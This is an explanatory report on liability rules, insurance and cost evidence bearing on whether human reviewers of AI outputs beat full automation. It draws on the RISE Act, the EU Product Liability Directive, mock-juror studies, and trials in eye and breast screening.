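The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a bill that U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make an AI developer immune from civil suits over an error such as a wrong dose if a "learned professional" was using the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including the hidden prompt. The developer could redact trade secrets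 unrelated to safety if it justified each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity for any harm the missing update caused. The bill would override state law on these claims, leaving the patient to sue the doctor and the hospital. An app that advises patients directly would get no immunity, which would encourage developers to sell through professionals.

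The bill's definition of a learned professional includes someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A patient could argue that a doctor who approved the dose without looking at it falls outside the definition, and that the developer therefore has no immunity. If courts agreed, developers would have a stake in whether professionals actually do the review. But the phrase may only describe what professionals are supposed to do, and the question may never reach a court. The bill is still in committee and will lapse if it isn't passed before this Congress ends in January 2027.

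California's vetoed AB 2575 would have moved liability the other way. According to Holland & Knight, it would have barred those who develop, modify, select or deploy clinical decision software from arguing that a licensed professional's act was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that the law treats as the real cause of the harm, and it can sometimes free a defendant from liability. The developer of the dosing program, for example, could now argue that any competent doctor would have rejected a tenfold dose. California already prohibits the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Legislature's *AB 2575*. Under the bill, developers could presumably still have asked a jury to assign the doctor a share of the fault.

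The bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, said it would free health workers from a "double bind" when AI gets something wrong. A spokesman for the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would protect clinicians from remedial action even when they overrode the AI and harmed a patient. Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care. According to Holland & Knight's summary, Newsom's stated objections concerned the ban on retaliation, so the liability clause could return in another bill.

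Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, which has not become law, would also give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and let injured people sue them over defective design. Under such a law, the developer of the dosing program could not rely on the doctor's approval alone as a defense, although a jury might still hold the doctor partly responsible.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

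The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. The injured patient must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and a manufacturer that refuses faces a presumption that the product was defective.

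Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the patient does not fall because a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. The developer of the dosing program would owe full compensation even though the doctor should have caught the mistake, and could then try to recover some of it from the hospital under national law. Article 15 stops the developer from limiting its liability to the patient by contract. It does not forbid a contract in which the hospital agrees to reimburse the developer, so a developer with enough bargaining power may still shift the cost to the hospital.

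Human review can also affect whether the product counts as defective. A court considers the instructions for use, so a developer could argue that a dosing program with occasional errors is safe when a doctor checks it, as the manual requires. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. If everyone in the industry knows that busy doctors approve such recommendations without reading them, the instruction should not help the developer much.

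The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so AI tools already on sale mostly stay under the old rules. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, and many will probably be late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and five had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft as of 4 December. In Britain, the Law Commission has also proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and its final report is due late that year.

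The directive helps a patient sue the manufacturer, but not the hospital whose reviewer was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims of the latter kind easier to prove, but it formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Hospitals therefore remain subject to ordinary national negligence law, which creates much of the financial pressure to hire careful reviewers.

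### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

Few AI malpractice cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked volunteers to act as jurors in hypothetical ones. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,334 American adults. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in another, a missed chest abnormality led to a death. Some participants read a version with no AI. In the other versions, the AI either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

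Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that, in the brain bleed case, participants judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had found the bleed. They were slightly more lenient when the AI also missed it than when no AI was used, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants became more lenient when they learned the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of its all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks that without this information people assume AI is always right.

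*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants that used the same case and always had the AI flag the bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants sided against the radiologist. When the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result and still found nothing, 74 of 140 did.

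| Experiment | What the participants read | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | AI also missed it, with its false omission rate given | about 33% |
| 2025 | AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found it, one reading | 75% |
| 2026 | AI found it, readings before and after | 53% |

The 22-point gap in the follow-up is unlikely to be chance, though with so few participants the true gap could be from about 11 to 33 points. Two readings brought the radiologist back to roughly the level of a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. It is unclear whether participants valued the second look or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Rule-makers would want to know, because recording a first opinion might be cheaper than reading everything twice.

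Given these results, doctors can protect themselves by agreeing with the AI whenever it flags something or by reading each scan twice. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". When they defer, patients undergo more follow-up scans and tests, and everyone pays for them. A reviewer who defers for this reason is no longer an independent check. Reading twice preserves some independence, but Bernstein acknowledged in a 2026 AJMC interview that it takes longer.

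The same pressure appears outside American juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after a doctor followed or rejected an AI's recommendation of either the standard dose or an unusual one. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

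Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice. They rated the unusual dose 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. Following the AI therefore raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose, slightly more than the 0.3 points gained by giving the standard dose. German doctors also gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to a colleague who rejected standard advice, and 6.03 to one who followed it.

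Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. They also report that accepting and rejecting unusual advice were statistically equivalent, but their test treated any difference within half a standard deviation as equivalent. Among Americans, that margin is about 0.8 points, larger than the 0.7-point gap they found between following and rejecting standard advice. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and trust in AI may have changed since. In all of these experiments, participants judged written summaries, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. The findings are better evidence about the direction of the pressure on doctors than about their odds of losing a trial.

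### Penalties as proof of real oversight

A client usually can't tell whether the people reviewing an AI-drafted contract could catch a mistake. A firm with capable reviewers can try to prove that they could by promising a large payment if its work turns out wrong, which a firm with sham reviewers could not afford to match. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a penalty of this kind courts would enforce. It does not estimate a point beyond which larger penalties make reviewers worse.

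The payment has to exceed the loss because clients cannot prove every error. If they can prove 51% of errors, the payment must be about 1.96 times the loss (1/0.51) for them to break even on average. In Bauer's model, the 51% can come from an 85% chance of proof, cut by 40% because the reviewer relies on the same AI model as the drafter and tends to share its mistakes.

A firm cannot credibly promise to pay more than its capital and insurance would cover, and courts may refuse to enforce a large penalty. American courts generally limit agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss, so in the model a promise to pay a large penalty does not work in the United States. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have enforced larger sums that are proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes they might enforce up to four times the loss, based on a case about interest on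 an overdue loan.

The model's key assumption is that a court would recognise human oversight as a legitimate interest only where the promise separates good firms from bad ones. What courts enforce then depends on what firms expect them to enforce. Let *m* be the multiple of the loss that firms expect courts to enforce, and let *F*(*m*) be the share of cases in which a promise of that size separates good firms from bad ones. Courts enforce four times the loss in those cases and compensation equal to the loss in the rest, so the next expected multiple is 1 + 3*F*(*m*).

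With Bauer's figures, if firms expect a multiple of 2, the promise works in about 46% of cases and the expected multiple rises to 2.38. If they expect 1.5, it works in about 1% of cases and the expected multiple falls to 1.03. Expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4, and those that start below it fall to 1, where no firm can prove its oversight this way. A temporary loss of insurance can push expectations below 1.77. If firms could cover only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations would not recover after the insurance returned, but they would recover from a one-period gap.

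Bauer acknowledges that no court has accepted the key assumption, and took the figures from legal sources and earlier modelling instead of estimating them from data. Software has checked the proof that, under the model's assumptions, a market below the tipping point stays there, but this is not evidence that judges behave as the model assumes. Firms could also avoid the penalty rules by writing the payment as a price adjustment, so the trap costs at most as much as redrafting the contract. The paper discloses that Bauer runs a compliance firm. The model also concerns clients who negotiate contracts, which most patients never do.

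### What insurers exclude

The insurance shock in Bauer's model has a real counterpart. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. They apply to general business liability policies, not the separate malpractice policies that usually cover professional mistakes. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader AI exclusion for several types of policy, including the errors-and-omissions cover that many professional firms buy.

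Malpractice policies typically cover claims arising from the services of a named professional or firm. A doctor who adopts a bad AI recommendation is probably covered, but a clinic whose software treats patients with no doctor involved may not be. The clinic could either hire a reviewer or buy a special policy, as Doctronic did. Insurers could also charge less for supervised AI. Htin points out that a firm will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than it saves in premiums, which amounts to the Learned Hand test with the insurer supplying the figures. There is little public evidence that malpractice insurers offer such discounts yet, and to set them they would need claims data that separates reviewed AI from unreviewed AI.

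The EU directive may also create gaps in insurance cover. Matheson warns that treating software as a product could blur the line between product liability and cyber insurance, and advises medical companies to check their professional indemnity policies too. A hospital that promises to reimburse a developer might find that its own insurance does not cover the payment.

### Lawyers, teachers and schools

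Lawyers remain answerable to their clients even when the software is at fault. American conduct rules generally stop a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice, while software companies routinely cap their liability in their terms of service. The EU directive will not change this much because it excludes purely financial losses, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes. A client who loses a claim because an AI tool miscalculated a deadline must seek compensation from the lawyer. But the client usually has to prove that the claim would otherwise have succeeded, so small errors and weak cases seldom lead to a suit.

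Teachers face far less liability for the quality of their work. American courts have been reluctant to hear suits over bad teaching since *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), in which a California appeal court rejected a claim by a school graduate who could barely read, partly because it saw no workable standard of care for teaching. A federal law of 2001 also shields teachers from many ordinary negligence claims. A school that let software do all its marking would therefore face almost no risk of a malpractice suit over bad marks. English law leaves slightly more room for negligence claims in education, since the House of Lords held in 2000 that a local authority could be liable when its educational psychologist failed to diagnose dyslexia.

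American schools face more legal risk when an automated decision takes something away from a person. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their district had violated due process by using algorithmic scores they could not check as grounds for dismissal. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test. A pupil suspended or refused special education because of a risk score might bring a similar claim, or one for discrimination. Schools have some legal reason to keep a person involved in decisions about discipline and placement, but hardly any to keep one involved in lessons or marking.

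## When paying for a reviewer costs less than full automation

A hospital that drops its reviewers saves their wages but pays for the errors they would have caught. If those errors cost more than the wages, human review is both cheaper and more accurate than full automation. The Learned Hand test makes the same comparison, but the X-ray example that illustrated it left out false overrides, where a reviewer replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one. When an AI system makes few errors, false overrides can determine whether a reviewer is worth paying for.

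### When blanket review pays

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and *L* the loss from each error that nobody corrects. Under pure automation, the expected loss is *pL* per case. Now suppose a reviewer checks every case at a cost of *c*, catches a share *d* of the AI's errors, and wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct outputs. The catches save *pdL* per case. The AI is right in a share 1 − *p* of cases, so false overrides add a loss of (1 − *p*)*fL*, assuming that a reviewer's error costs as much as the AI's. Blanket review therefore pays if

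*c* < *L*[*pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose an error costs $2,000, a review costs $20, and the reviewer corrects 60% of errors but introduces errors into 1% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer fixes an error in 3% of cases and creates one in 0.95%, so each $20 review prevents $41 of harm on average. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the reviewer fixes an error in 1.2% of cases and creates one in 0.98%, so each review prevents $4.40 of harm on average.

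With these figures, blanket review breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 3.3%. If the reviewer never overrode a correct output, the break-even rate would be 1.7%, so false overrides matter about as much as the reviewer's pay. Below about 1.6%, even an unpaid reviewer would do more harm than good.

### Reviewing only the risky cases

Suppose someone can pick out the 20% of cases that contain 80% of the errors. If the AI's overall error rate is 2%, it is wrong in 8% of the selected cases and 0.5% of the others. Averaged over all cases, reviewing only the selected ones prevents $15.52 of harm per case and costs $4. Reviewing the others would cause $13.90 of net harm per case checked, before counting the reviewer's pay, which is why reviewing every case does so badly.

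The table gives the expected cost per case, including both errors and review.

| AI's error rate | Pure automation | Blanket review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100.00 | $79.00 | $59.20 |
| 2% | $40.00 | $55.60 | $28.48 |
| 1% | $20.00 | $47.80 | $18.24 |
| 0.5% | $10.00 | $43.90 | $13.12 |

Selective review costs less than full automation when the error rate is above about 0.8%. It also costs less than blanket review at every error rate in the table, including 5%, where blanket review itself costs less than full automation. A law that requires a person to check every case can therefore cost more and leave more errors than one that requires checks on a well-chosen fifth of cases.

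The selection can be worse than in the example and still cover the cost of review. At an error rate of 2%, the selected fifth needs to contain about a third of the errors. A random fifth would contain a fifth of them, and would save $0.88 for $4. Random checks, like the monthly ones in Utah's Doctronic pilot, are therefore unlikely to pay for themselves through the errors they correct, but they are still worth having because the regulator can use them to estimate *p*.

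The loss from an error also varies from case to case. A mistake in prescribing a blood thinner, for example, usually does more harm than one in prescribing an acne cream. The best cases to review are therefore those where a reviewer could prevent the most expected loss, which may not be the ones where the AI is least certain.

### What the formula leaves out

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on whether they have knowledge that the AI lacks. Suppose the reviewer made so many of the same mistakes as the AI that the catch rate halved to 30%. Even with an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewing every case would prevent only $11 of harm per case, which is less than the review costs.

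*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people who treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they already know and so count the same evidence twice. When the person's and the AI's information overlap heavily, giving the person AI assistance is never the best option. As the AI improves, the best option switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

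The formula also leaves out the harm caused by delay, such as the pain a patient may be in while waiting for approval of an operation. It leaves out some benefits of review too. Corrections show the developer where the AI goes wrong, and people may accept a decision more readily if a person made it. The formula also treats the price of a review as fixed, although a law requiring every hospital to hire reviewers could raise it.

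### Singapore's eye-screening model

AI can grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage in the Medicare billing example, without human help, so researchers can compare full automation with human review directly. In *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared the costs of three arrangements for 39,006 patients in Singapore. Human grading, the existing system, cost US$77 per patient per year. Full automation would have cost $66. The cheapest arrangement, at $62, used AI to grade every photograph and people to check the ones it flagged.

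This was selective review, because no person looked at the photographs that the AI cleared.

The AI-only arrangement cost more than the mixed one mainly because the AI raised too many false alarms. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) gives the specificity used in the model (the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears) as 81.8% for the AI alone and 99.6% for the AI followed by human graders. Out of 1,000 people who did not need a specialist, the AI alone would have referred 182, and the mixed system four. The graders cost less than the unnecessary consultations they prevented. A review, *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* (Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), reports that the results were most sensitive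 to the cost of graders, specificity and the cost of information technology. The AI's specificity mattered most to the cost difference.

Xie and colleagues gave all three arrangements the same sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a test finds), 89.9%, so their ranking doesn't reflect any difference in missed disease. Using the same figure also amounts to assuming that graders never dismissed a true case the AI had flagged, which is the mistaken override that would hurt patients most.

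Only the cost of human grading came from actual practice, and the researchers simulated the other two costs. Leigh and colleagues also note conflicts of interest over patents in the study. The AI was an image classifier that predates generative AI. The $4 advantage of adding graders depends heavily on the classifier's poor specificity. Several later studies in Leigh and colleagues' review report a specificity of about 98% for AI systems. At that level, the AI alone would wrongly refer about 20 people in 1,000 instead of 182, and the advantage would probably disappear.

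### Other cost comparisons

Tufail, Rudisill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, seem to have reached the opposite result in England. They ran grading software on photographs of 20,258 patients and compared using it to replace the first human grader with using it to filter out healthy patients before that grader saw the photographs. Both saved money compared with human grading, but the filter was less cost-effective. According to Leigh and colleagues, screening with a program called Retmarker, for example, cost about $31 per patient when the software replaced the first grader and $32.48 when it acted as a filter, compared with $39.25 for human grading.

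Neither option was full automation, because people still graded the patients the software flagged. The English study is therefore evidence about how many stages of human grading to keep, and it does not contradict the finding from Singapore that one stage can be cheaper than none. The English study also used older software. EyeArt, the other program that saved money, correctly cleared only about 20% of patients without retinopathy, so using it as a filter saved the graders little work.

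Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China*, put the cost of screening one Shanghai resident at $10.10 with human experts and $9.60 with fully automated AI. Over a lifetime, the AI saved about $83 per resident but led to slightly worse health, and the researchers judged the experts worth the extra cost. However, they assumed that the experts never made a mistake, which means a catch rate of 100% and no false overrides in the formula.

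In the Shanghai study, the AI reported at once while the experts took about two weeks, and faster results may lead more patients to see a specialist. The study's result also depended on assuming no such effect. The researchers calculated that a 7.5% increase in attendance could make the AI both cheaper and better. A 2022 American model by Fuller and colleagues, reviewed by Leigh and colleagues, assumed a much larger effect, with 55% of low-income patients following up after AI screening and 12% after human screening.

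Most of the other eye studies cannot show whether a reviewer is cheaper than full automation, because they compare AI only with existing practice. For example, *Population impact and cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening* (Hu, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) found that automated screening would save money in Australia, but did not estimate the cost of having people check the flagged photographs. About a third of the 18 studies in Leigh and colleagues' review reported financial conflicts of interest with AI companies.

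Newer models of breast screening include a fully automated option, but their results differ. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, estimated that replacing both human readers in UK screening with AI would save about £160 per woman, while replacing one would save £31. Keeping one reader would cost £128 more and add health worth about £2, if a year of healthy life is valued at £20,000. The health estimate for AI alone is very uncertain, but even at its most pessimistic end, keeping the reader would add health worth only about £19. In contrast, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* finds a radiologist with AI more cost-effective when health is valued less and AI alone more cost-effective when it is valued more. Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, in *Economics of AI and human task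 sharing for decision making*, found that sending only ambiguous or high-risk scans to radiologists cut costs by up to 30%, according to the Illinois News Bureau.

### Finding the right cases

Having people review only some cases works only if those cases include most of the errors that matter. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*, tried this on eye photographs of government employees in Guangzhou, China. AI graded 88,363 images and people regraded 8,975. The graders' pay came to $1,544, compared with an estimated $15,202 for grading every image by hand, though this excludes the cost of the AI. The reported time saving of 76% understates the benefit because it counts the computer's 85 hours as human work. Human grading time fell by about 90%, from an estimated 543 hours to 55.

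Accuracy is harder to judge. On the first set of images, the AI appeared to find 97% of the cases that needed a specialist. The figure averaged 85% over the next seven years and was 72% in the final year. These figures may be too high, because people regraded every image the AI flagged but only a small share of those it cleared.

In the first set, people regraded 2,124 cleared images and found seven missed cases. A random sample made up 1,500 of those images, and most of the rest came from patients who had another flagged image. The published counts do not show how many of the seven cases came from the random sample. If all of them did, the roughly 31,000 cleared images would contain nearly 150 missed cases, and the AI would have found fewer than 60% of the true total. If none did, the 97% figure could be about right. A hospital that checks only flagged cases would never learn how many the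 AI misses, so it also needs to check a random sample of cleared cases that is large enough to reveal rare misses.

How readily the AI should flag a case depends on costs as well as accuracy. Leigh and colleagues describe a 2024 model for China that compared 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity. The most cost-effective combination detected 96.9% of patients with disease and correctly cleared 80.3% of those without it. The most accurate one cleared more people correctly but missed more disease. The extra false alarms were worth accepting because an undetected case can lead to blindness and expensive treatment.

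### Dividing cases between people and AI

Economists have also tried to measure which cases people should decide. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked American volunteers to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. The volunteers saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Unlike GPT-4o, the volunteers could search the web.

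In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and the researchers recorded how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate. When the estimate was 50%, the AI could do no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than the AI. The two were equally accurate when the estimate was about 33% or 69%, so the most accurate policy was to let people decide the statements in between and automate the rest.

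The researchers then tested several policies on new volunteers.

| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Requiring a person to decide every case produced worse results than full automation, even when the person had the AI's help. Dividing the cases between people and the AI produced better results than either. On the uncertain statements, showing people the AI's estimate raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A hospital in a similar position could hide the AI's answer from its reviewers and get an independent opinion with almost no loss of accuracy.

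People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI's estimate too little weight would raise it by only 0.1. Reduced effort mattered less. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when its estimate was 50%, but this did little overall damage to their own judgements.

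The volunteers were not professionals, who may make different mistakes. In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, radiologists judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI's predictions only about a quarter of the weight they deserved. They also did not properly account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concludes that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best system gives each case either to a person or to AI, and "rarely to a human" with AI assistance. Although the two groups erred for different reasons, dividing the cases between people and AI worked better than giving a person AI assistance on all of them.

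The benefit of dividing cases between people and AI shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used the volunteers' earlier responses to estimate results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to the web. Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. If people decided every case with its help, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its estimated advantage over full automation would drop from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These figures may understate Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

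These estimates also show how well an AI's own uncertainty picks out its errors. Sol would be wrong on between 31% and 50% of the statements it left to people. These statements, 13.9% of the total, would therefore contain between a third and a half of its errors, so Sol would be 2.3 to 3.7 times as likely to be wrong on one of them as on an average statement. In the worked example, this ratio was four, because a fifth of the cases held 80% of the errors. Sol's true ratio is probably closer to 2.3 than to 3.7, because most of the statements it would leave to people lie near the edges of the uncertain range.

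Agarwal and colleagues' best policy maximises accuracy without counting the reviewer's pay. Dividing the share of cases reviewed by the gain in accuracy gives the number of reviews needed for each extra correct answer, which is about 20 with GPT-4o and 35 with Sol. At $20 a review, each extra correct answer would cost about $400 with GPT-4o and $700 with Sol. Selective review would therefore be worth paying for with either model if an error cost $2,000, but only with GPT-4o if an error cost $500. An organisation using Sol could do better by sending people fewer cases than the most accurate policy would, because a person adds almost nothing on statements at the edges of the range sent for review.

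## Evidence from medicine on clinicians working with AI

The volunteers who judged Wikipedia statements did better with GPT-4o's help than without it, but worse than GPT-4o alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern on average across 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average Hedges' *g* of 0.53 over 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons where researchers also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

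Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 5.3 points more than people alone, which is augmentation. They would not show synergy, because they would score 3.5 points less than the person or the AI working alone, whichever did better. A 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older, non-generative systems, found values of 0.64 and −0.23 for the same two comparisons. The two meta-analyses share very few studies, so the pattern is probably not limited to one generation of software.

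Fewer than one in ten of the 2026 comparisons included the AI alone, so most research on people working with AI cannot show whether requiring a person beats automation. Even the 171 that did include it don't fully answer the question, because they compare the pair with whichever of the two did better alone, while a legislator needs to compare the pair with the AI alone. In some experiments the person did better than the AI, so the pair could do worse than the person and still beat the AI.

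Pairs came closer to synergy when the person and the AI handled different subtasks. For example, software might measure a tumour and a doctor choose the treatment. The Wikipedia experiment instead sent whole cases to one or the other. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

The results also varied widely, and more than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Medicine has enough good studies of its own that there is no need to rely on the average.

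### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which AI decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

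The AI scored each breast cancer screening scan from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). Radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

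Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

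*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Reading without AI would presumably have caught some of the rest at a later round, and finding those sooner may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm. The researchers did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so the size of each group is unknown.

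In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI, joined by a second for the riskiest scans, can do as well as or better than two radiologists without AI. It had no AI-only arm, so it did not test whether the first radiologist is necessary.

A Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023) did test AI alone. AI and two radiologists each assessed scans from the same 55,581 women, so the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found. The table gives the results as Sossavi and colleagues report them.

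| Who read the scans | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 29.3 |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 15.5 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 28.0 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 31 |

AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. Adding one radiologist to the AI would have found about 15 more cancers among all the women screened and recalled nearly 700 more women. That is about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with an average of six or seven recalls per cancer under ordinary double reading. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a late diagnosis against a frightening false alarm. The AI's low recall rate may also be partly due to human judgement, since scans on which readers disagreed went to a consensus meeting of radiologists.

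Sossavi and colleagues left AI-only results out of their pooled estimates because such arms "have no direct clinical analogue". That is reasonable for a review of current screening programmes, but it omits the evidence most relevant to whether the law should require a human reader.

A Spanish trial went further than MASAI in letting AI act alone. Scans from 31,301 women went through two procedures in parallel, according to the trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI alone declared the low-risk scans normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second procedure cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also found 15% more cancers, with nearly 15% more recalls, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Because radiologists also read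 the scans that the AI had cleared, the researchers could see cancers that the AI missed and the radiologists caught.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in a test on 115,973 past scans in Britain, Google's mammography AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI also wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a scan because the new scans differed from the earlier ones. A screening service that stopped having people read every scan would therefore still need people to monitor the system. They could do this using overall recall and detection rates, but a rule requiring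 a signature on each scan would not make anyone do it.

### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

The previous section mentioned an experiment in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The current version of the paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), describes how that happened. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist saw the AI's predictions for only some patients, and clinical histories for only some. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that saw only the X-ray. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the answers that counted as correct.

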